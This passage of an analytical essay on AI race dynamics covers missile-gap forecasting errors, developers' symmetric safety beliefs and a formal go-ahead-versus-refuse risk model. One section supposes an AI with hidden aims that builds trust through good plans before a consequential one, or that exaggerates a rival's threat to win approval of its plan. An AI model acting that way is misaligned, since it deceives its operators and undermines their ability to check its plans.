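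Forecasters also have reason to lean towards alarm, since missing a real threat is usually worse for them than exaggerating one. Suppose a rival's lag is equally likely to be anything from 4 to 12 months, and the forecaster considers each month of overstating the lag *k* times as bad as a month of understating it. The best figure to report then has a 1/(*k* + 1) chance of exceeding the true lag. If *k* is 4, that figure is 5.6 months, although the middle of the range is 8.

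Erring on the side of overestimating a rival is sensible when deciding how soon to have defences ready. It is a mistake when a leader is deciding whether to build a dangerous system, because building it carries its own risk of catastrophe, and exaggerating the rival makes the leader more willing to take that risk. The forecaster should report the whole range of estimates and let the decision-maker weigh the consequences of being wrong.

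Exaggeration did harm in the missile case too. Parkinson and Potter say that the controversy led directly to the U-2 spy flight of 1 May 1960, when the Soviet Union shot down the plane. The United States then stopped flying U-2s over Soviet territory, which left it without its best source of evidence until satellites replaced them.

People who estimate a rival's strength often gain from a particular answer. Compton's warning supported his request to speed up his own project. The estimate of August 1960 contained 36 dissenting footnotes, which Parkinson and Potter say served the short-term interests of the individual military services. The Air Force, which operated America's bombers and land-based missiles, predicted the largest Soviet force. In AI, the best-informed people often work for companies that want looser regulation, tighter chip controls or more investment, and a close Chinese rival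 helps them argue for each.

### When every developer thinks it is the safest

It is harder to correct errors about how safe a rival is, because safety can't be counted the way launchers can. Developers also judge rivals against themselves, and they tend to think well of themselves.

Concern about careless AI developers has helped to produce three more developers. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if somebody was going to develop AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They helped to found OpenAI that year. In 2021 several people who had left OpenAI, partly over safety, founded Anthropic. Musk set up xAI in 2023 and presented it as a safer alternative to the existing companies, but it now ranks well below OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index.

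If five developers each believe they are the safest of the five, at least four are wrong. Suppose each puts the risk of catastrophe from its own system at 4% and the risk from any other developer's system at 10%. Every system then has one estimate of 4%, from its maker, and four of 10%. An outsider with no reason to trust one developer's judgment more than another's would average these and put the risk from every system at 8.8%. The case for going first then disappears, because even if the leader's success stopped the rival completely, it would only replace one 8.8% risk with another.

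Each developer also treats the others' progress as a reason to continue. Each can then say it correctly predicted that the others would carry on, although its own work encouraged them to. The fact that rivals are continuing therefore doesn't show that they would continue if the leader stopped.

Part of this objection does not apply to the more modest belief that at least one other developer is less safe than a leader's own, since four of the five developers can hold that belief correctly. But a leader who relies on it still has to name the less safe developer and show that going ahead would reduce the danger from that developer.

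The best reply to the symmetry problem is that developers can hold the same belief for different reasons, and some may have real evidence. Even if four developers have no basis for claiming to be the safest, a fifth might. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* sets a demanding condition for acting on such a claim. It accepts that a company that knew how to align powerful AI, or make it reliably do what people intend, ought to win a race against companies that didn't, but it called the question academic at the time because nobody knew how. Caring more about safety than a rival does is a much weaker qualification than having solved alignment.

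Useful evidence is hard for a careless developer to produce. Almost any company can write a mission statement or publish a framework. It is much harder to do better than a rival when the same outside evaluators ask both companies the same questions, or to give up substantial revenue to fix a danger that nobody outside had noticed. Assessors could also ask each company's safety staff, in confidence, which *other* developer they consider the most careful. Staff couldn't name their own employer, though friendships and grudges would still affect their answers.

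By this standard, Anthropic and OpenAI can fairly claim that their released models resist misuse better than those of xAI or DeepSeek, but no developer has comparable evidence about its control of unreleased models.

### Correcting for the errors

An assessor should give ranges, but a range helps only if it covers the right uncertainties. The American agencies forecast 140 to 200 Soviet launchers for mid-1961, basing the low figure on the output of one missile factory and the high figure on two. This range left out the possibility that Soviet leaders did not want many of these missiles. Similarly, the range of 2.8 to 5.3 months for Kimi K3's lag reflects uncertainty in benchmark scores but leaves out the possibility of hidden models, a theft, or a decision in Beijing to pool the country's chips. Before settling on a range, an assessor should list the decisions and events that would put the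 rival outside it, then either widen the range to include them or treat them as separate scenarios.

Estimates are better when they come from people with no stake in the answer, but such people are hard to find. The panel that advised the CIA on Soviet missiles in 1959 included people from Hughes Aircraft and the American services' missile programmes, because few others understood the subject. It nevertheless revised the estimate of Soviet urgency downwards. Where independent experts are scarce, an assessor can have people with opposing interests examine the same evidence. The Air Force kept its list of suspected launch sites largely to itself until a committee made it share the list in 1960. The joint review found no confirmed operational site on the list outside the test range. A developer that cites secret knowledge of a rival's progress should similarly have to show it to someone who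 would benefit from proving it wrong.

Forecasters should also record predictions that can soon be checked. In November 1958 the CIA's panel expected 20 to 30 more Soviet missile tests by the following July. By late August there had been only 15. The panel concluded that the Soviet programme was moving at a deliberate pace and was not a crash effort. It still thought 400 to 500 missiles could be operational by late 1962, so it had corrected only part of its error after the failed prediction.

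Reviewing old estimates is much less useful when there are no new facts to check them against. In March 1957 the CIA's *Validity Study of NIE 11-6-54* re-examined earlier missile estimates and found that firm evidence was still extremely scarce. The forecast of 500 missiles came nine months later.

AI forecasts are easier to check, because new models appear every few weeks. A simple way to score them is the Brier score, which squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives a 90% chance that a released Chinese model will match Claude Mythos Preview by the end of March 2027, the score is 0.01 if one does and 0.81 if none does. Somebody who says 50% scores 0.25 either way. One score is weak evidence, but a few dozen predictions about release dates, benchmark scores and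 chip supplies would show whose judgment to take seriously and whether it leans towards alarm or complacency.

A leader that goes ahead because of a rival should also record in advance what evidence about that rival would change its mind. Otherwise it may learn that the rival is less of a threat and carry on anyway, as the Manhattan Project did in 1944. Anthropic could include this record in its Risk Reports, alongside any comparison with its competitors.

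## Combining the estimates into a decision

A leader can say in advance what evidence about a rival would change its mind only if it knows how much each estimate affects the decision. A simple model shows this by comparing the chance of a catastrophe if the leader goes ahead with the chance if it refuses. It needs five numbers between 0 and 1:

- *p* is the chance that the leader's system causes a catastrophe if the leader goes ahead.
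- *q* is the chance that a rival builds a comparable system if the leader refuses.
- *r* is the chance that the rival's system causes a catastrophe if the rival builds it.
- *s* is the share of the rival's risk that the time gained by refusing removes, for example through better safety research and defences.
- *k* is the chance that a rival builds an unsafe system even after the leader has gone ahead.

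If the leader refuses, the chance of a catastrophe is *q*·*r*·(1 − *s*). If it goes ahead, the catastrophe can come from its own system or, if that turns out to be safe, from a rival's. Going ahead therefore carries less risk only if:

*p* + (1 − *p*)·*k*·*r* < *q*·*r*·(1 − *s*)

Solving for *p* gives the highest risk the leader's own system can carry before refusing becomes safer:

*p* < (*q*·*r*·(1 − *s*) − *k*·*r*) / (1 − *k*·*r*)

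All five numbers have to cover the same period, such as the next five years. A delay that pushes the rival's system beyond that period lowers *q*, while a shorter delay raises *s*. An assessor who counts the same delay in both will exaggerate the benefit of restraint. If the leader's success would halve the danger from the rival's system without stopping the rival, the assessor can halve *k*.

### Four illustrative cases

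The inputs in this table are invented to show how the model works.

| Illustration | *q* | *r* | *s* | *k* | Highest *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reckless rival that the leader's success stops | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.32 |
| The same rival, with an even chance of carrying on | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.155 |
| The same again, but half as dangerous | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.07 |
| A rival that may not build, and more time gained | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.065 |

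The top row assumes, as the claim does, that the rival is certain to carry on anyway. That assumption would justify building a system with up to nearly a one-in-three chance of causing a catastrophe. If the rival has only an even chance of carrying on, that limit falls by half.

These limits can be compared with published estimates from people in the field. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong, and computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's estimate of 20%. Both would pass the test in the top row and fail it in the bottom two. In the second row, Bengio's estimate fails and Amodei's range falls on both sides of the limit. Because these estimates cover AI as a whole and *p* covers only one developer's decision, *p* should normally be lower.

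Two results don't depend on the invented numbers. If *k* is at least as large as *q*·(1 − *s*), going ahead can't be safer, however low *p* is. That condition doesn't include the rival's recklessness, *r*, so however dangerous the rival is, going ahead can be safer only if it makes the rival's system less likely or less harmful. Going ahead also can't be safer if the rival is exactly as careful as the leader, because refusing then leaves a risk of at most *p*.

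The test only compares two risks, and the lower one may still be far too high. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object that AI companies and safety organisations have promoted risk tolerances skewed by a supposed arms race, and have taken decisions about acceptable risk away from democratic processes. No regulator of aircraft or nuclear plants, for example, would accept the top row's 32% chance of disaster because a foreign operator was worse. An assessor should therefore report both risks alongside the verdict, so that a government can see when both options are intolerable and try to change the rival's behaviour instead.

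### How much confidence a plan needs

When an AI proposes an unverifiable plan, one its operators can't check for safety, acting on it counts as going ahead, and *p* is the chance that the plan causes a catastrophe. The operators therefore need to be at least 1 − *p* confident in the AI, which is about 68%, 84.5%, 93% and 93.5% in the four cases. The plan from the earlier example, with a 92% chance of being safe, would pass in the first two cases and fail in the other two.

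Operators could gain such confidence from a record of earlier plans that worked. Suppose each plan has the same independent chance of failing. To be 95% sure that this chance is below 32%, operators would need eight successes without a failure. For a limit of 15.5% they would need 18, and for 6.5% they would need 45. But these calculations assume that the new plan is like the old ones. An AI with hidden aims could make good plans until operators trusted it with an important one, in which case a long record of success would be weak evidence about that plan.

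The operators may also depend on the AI for the other inputs. An AI could make its plan more likely to be accepted by exaggerating the threat from the rival instead of the safety of the plan. In the fourth case, raising *q* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the required confidence from 93.5% to 81%. Operators who can't check the plan should at least get their estimates of the rival from a source other than the AI that proposed it.

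### Which inputs matter most

In the second case, changing *q*, *r*, *s* or *k* by 0.1 moves the limit on *p* by four or five percentage points. How much each input matters therefore depends mostly on how uncertain it is. The next table starts from that case and varies one input at a time over a range that seems reasonable given the evidence, though the ranges are a matter of judgement.

| Input | Range | Highest *p* at the low end | Highest *p* at the high end |
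|---|---|---|---|
| *q* | 0.6 to 1 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| *r* | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| *s* | 0 to 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.065 |
| *k* | 0 to 0.9 | 0.32 | None |

The input *k* has the widest range and the least evidence behind it. *In Defense of the Arms Races that End Arms Races* supports a low value, arguing that starting a race may make sense if you would win it now and a nastier one is otherwise inevitable. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* asks what good it does to reach human-level AI a year or two early and then stand by while rivals catch up. Unless the leader can say what it would do with that time, *k* should be close to *q*.

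Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, doubts that even a large advantage would be enough. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and still failed to impose its will. Those wars attempted something harder than the model requires, since stopping a country from building one kind of AI system is easier than replacing its government. But China has nuclear weapons, and a leader that threatened its data centres would be risking a war. An estimate of *k* near zero is justified only with a specific and believable account of how the leader would stop its rivals.

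The next most uncertain input is *r*, because outsiders can't test a rival's unreleased systems. Competitors usually match a leading model within months, so the evidence on *q* is much better for a pause by one company than for a pause by a whole country, whose rivals would lose models to copy.

Estimating *s* requires knowing how fast extra time reduces the danger. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of a race between two countries, assumes that a month of safety research removes about 8% of the leader's remaining danger and 4% of the follower's. At the follower's rate, reaching an *s* of 0.1 takes about two and a half months of delay, and reaching 0.3 takes just over eight. Those delays are close to the lags among American companies and between the two countries, so the values in the cases are at least consistent with each other. Gan's rates are assumptions, fitted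 in part to a worked example by the AI Futures Project.

The leader also has to estimate its own *p*, which it can easily understate by treating the danger as if it came all at once. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) separates the danger of training a stronger model from the danger of using one, which accumulates with each month of use. A 1% chance of catastrophe a month adds up to about 11% in a year. At that rate, the total risk would pass a limit of 6.5% in less than seven months and a limit of 32% in a little over three years.

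### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out the benefits of the leader's system, such as new medicines. Including them would strengthen the case for going ahead, but by less than their full value, because refusing often only delays the benefits and a rival's system would provide some of them.

Harms short of catastrophe, by contrast, mostly favor refusing. If the leader goes ahead, the world faces break-ins and misuse from the leader's system and perhaps from the rival's as well, whereas if the leader refuses, it faces them only from the rival's, if the rival builds one. Going ahead could still lead to less harm if the rival's system were much more harmful and the leader's success prevented it.

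The model also assigns no harm to a rival's victory if the rival's system is safe. Anthropic disagrees, pointing out that the Chinese Communist Party already uses AI to censor speech, repress dissidents and strengthen its army. An assessor can include this harm by expressing it as a fraction *v* of the harm of a catastrophe and adding *q*·(1 − *r*)·*v* to the expected harm of refusing. In the fourth case, a *v* of 0.1 raises the limit on *p* from 0.065 to about 0.10. Anthropic's argument doesn't help a company whose nearest rival is another American company.

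The size of *v* is a value judgement, but it should be less than 1 if the catastrophe is human extinction. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a model that treats defeat by a rival state as no better than destruction by AI, and concedes that this is probably unrealistic. Correcting this assumption makes breaking an agreement more tempting in that model, because losing the resulting race is less terrible. In the decision here, though, it makes refusing more attractive, because the risk the leader takes by refusing is defeat.

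Going ahead has political dangers too. Mateusz warns that a race for dominance could tempt the losing side to strike first, and that victory could concentrate power in a small ruling group in the winning country. A war that the leader's project provoked belongs in *p*. Leaving out either danger makes going ahead look better than it is.

### When the leader and the rival share flaws

The formula treats the two systems' failures as independent, so a safe result for the leader doesn't change the estimate for the rival. But developers train AI in similar ways, and a rival that copies the leader's models or methods may copy their flaws. In Gan's scenario, 81% of the follower's progress at the start comes from the leader. That figure follows from the lags Gan assumes and measures capability, so it shows only how much a follower could inherit. Direct evidence on inherited flaws is scarce.

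Suppose that every flaw that would make the leader's system fail would also make the rival's fail, while the rival's system may have other flaws as well. If the leader's system turns out to be safe, the rival's risk falls from *r* to (*r* − *p*)/(1 − *p*), because the common flaws are absent. The limit then becomes:

*p* < *r*·(*q*·(1 − *s*) − *k*) / (1 − *k*)

Assuming complete overlap raises the limit from 0.155 to about 0.25 in the second case, and from 0.065 to 0.075 in the fourth. That assumption is extreme, but partial overlap also raises the limit. For given values of *p* and *r*, assuming independence therefore biases the decision against going ahead.

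Copying can also make going ahead more dangerous. If the leader refuses, the rival has no new system to copy flaws from, so its risk may be lower than if the leader had gone ahead. A rival could also copy the leader's capabilities without its safeguards. And if the leader relies on its own AI to detect or contain a rival's, the two may have the same blind spot, which would raise *k*. An assessor who thinks these effects are large should use a separate value of *r* for each branch of the decision.

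An incident that exposes a weakness common to all developers raises both *p* and *r*. When *k* is zero, the limit on *p* is proportional to *r*, so doubling both *p* and *r* does not change the decision.

### Options between going ahead and refusing

Comparing only two options can make going ahead look justified when a third would be safer. Take the second case again, with a *p* of 0.12. The total risk is 29.6% if the leader goes ahead at full speed and 32.4% if it refuses. Now suppose the leader slows down enough to halve *p*, but this creates a 10% chance that the rival finishes first and the leader then stops. The risk is 24.8% if the leader still finishes first and 36% if the rival does. The weighted average is about 26%, lower than the risk of either original option. Slowing down remains safer than full speed until the chance of the rival finishing first exceeds about 43%.

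Leaving out such options therefore favours full speed whenever it beats a complete refusal. Pacing could also lower *k* because, Parrack argues, it gives American companies time to secure models that a rival might otherwise steal. If operators cannot verify a plan, they might carry out only the steps they could reverse, or ask a differently trained AI to look for faults.

Some ways of slowing down are worse than others. Gan finds that a monthly ceiling on the leader's risk can raise total risk while a rival is racing, even though it makes the leader's own development safer. The ceiling slows the leader most near the end of development, when its models are most capable, so the rival can catch up at a dangerous stage. Requiring a minimum amount of computing power for safety work spreads the delay more evenly.

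### Published models of the same choice

Gan's model is close in form to the one here, but it adds up the danger month by month. If the leader stops, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes. The chance of a catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, but 29% if the leader alone pauses for 12 months. The leader keeps its place and gains a year of safety research, so in this scenario pausing is much safer even though the rival carries on.

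That result assumes that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other (*k* = 0). Gan tests this assumption for a 24-month pause by both countries. The chance of a catastrophe is 7% if the assumption holds and 79% if the follower continues to the end. These figures are not forecasts, because they come from an illustrative scenario in which development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. The difference between them is still a strong reason to investigate *k* first.

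*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026), a companion paper on companies in one country, puts the risk at 75% when three laboratories race and 6% when a common rule sets the pace that is best for them jointly. If the rule may delay them by at most 12 months, the risk is 47%. Restraint by one laboratory achieves much less than a common rule. Each laboratory bears only part of the danger it creates but gets the full advantage of being early, so in the model it accepts a month of delay only if the cut in danger is 33 times as large as the industry would require if it decided jointly. A company's decision to go ahead is therefore poor evidence that going ahead lowers the total risk.

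*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) models when a country should pause out of self-interest even if its rival races. In the model, a country that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that pauses develops with maximum safety and may still win. If the winner takes all and there is little uncertainty, a country level with its rival should pause if a catastrophe would be at least 8.9 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. The threshold falls to 1.4 for a country with a lead of 0.2 on the model's scale, which is slightly more than the 0.15 advantage that racing gives.

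Their result favours restraint more than the model here does, for two reasons. Their "pause" is a form of careful development, so it resembles pacing more than refusal. They also give both racers the same 15% risk, which leaves out the claim that the rival is more dangerous. But they assume that the race stops once somebody wins. This makes racing look safer than it would be if the loser kept building, which they acknowledge might happen.

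Other models differ on whether greater danger discourages a race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), greater danger encourages one. A catastrophe would hurt everyone equally, so its harm cancels out of the comparison between moving first and moving second, and the choice depends on the prize. Similarly, the two risks compared here are identical if a rival is certain to build an equally risky system, the delay achieves nothing and the first system ends the race (*q* = 1, *r* = *p*, and *s* = *k* = 0). They no longer cancel if the rival might not build or if the extra time makes its system safer.

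*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion by modeling two companies that earn profits continuously and watch each other's progress. It compares two patterns, racing and pacing. Only racing is stable when the danger is low, either can be stable when the danger is intermediate, and only pacing can be stable when the danger is high, because a disaster would end both companies' profits. Pacing is harder to sustain if companies can hide new capabilities, since a company that cheats can build a larger lead before the other responds.

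If Fudenberg and Koh are right, *q* and *r* are connected. A rival that knew its system had a 40% chance of destroying everything it valued would have a strong reason not to build it. An assessor who gives both a high value should therefore be able to explain why the rival would go ahead. The rival might not believe in the danger, it might think somebody else will build the system anyway, or it might value the prize enough to gamble. Evidence about the danger could lower *q* in the first case, and a credible promise of restraint could lower it in the second.
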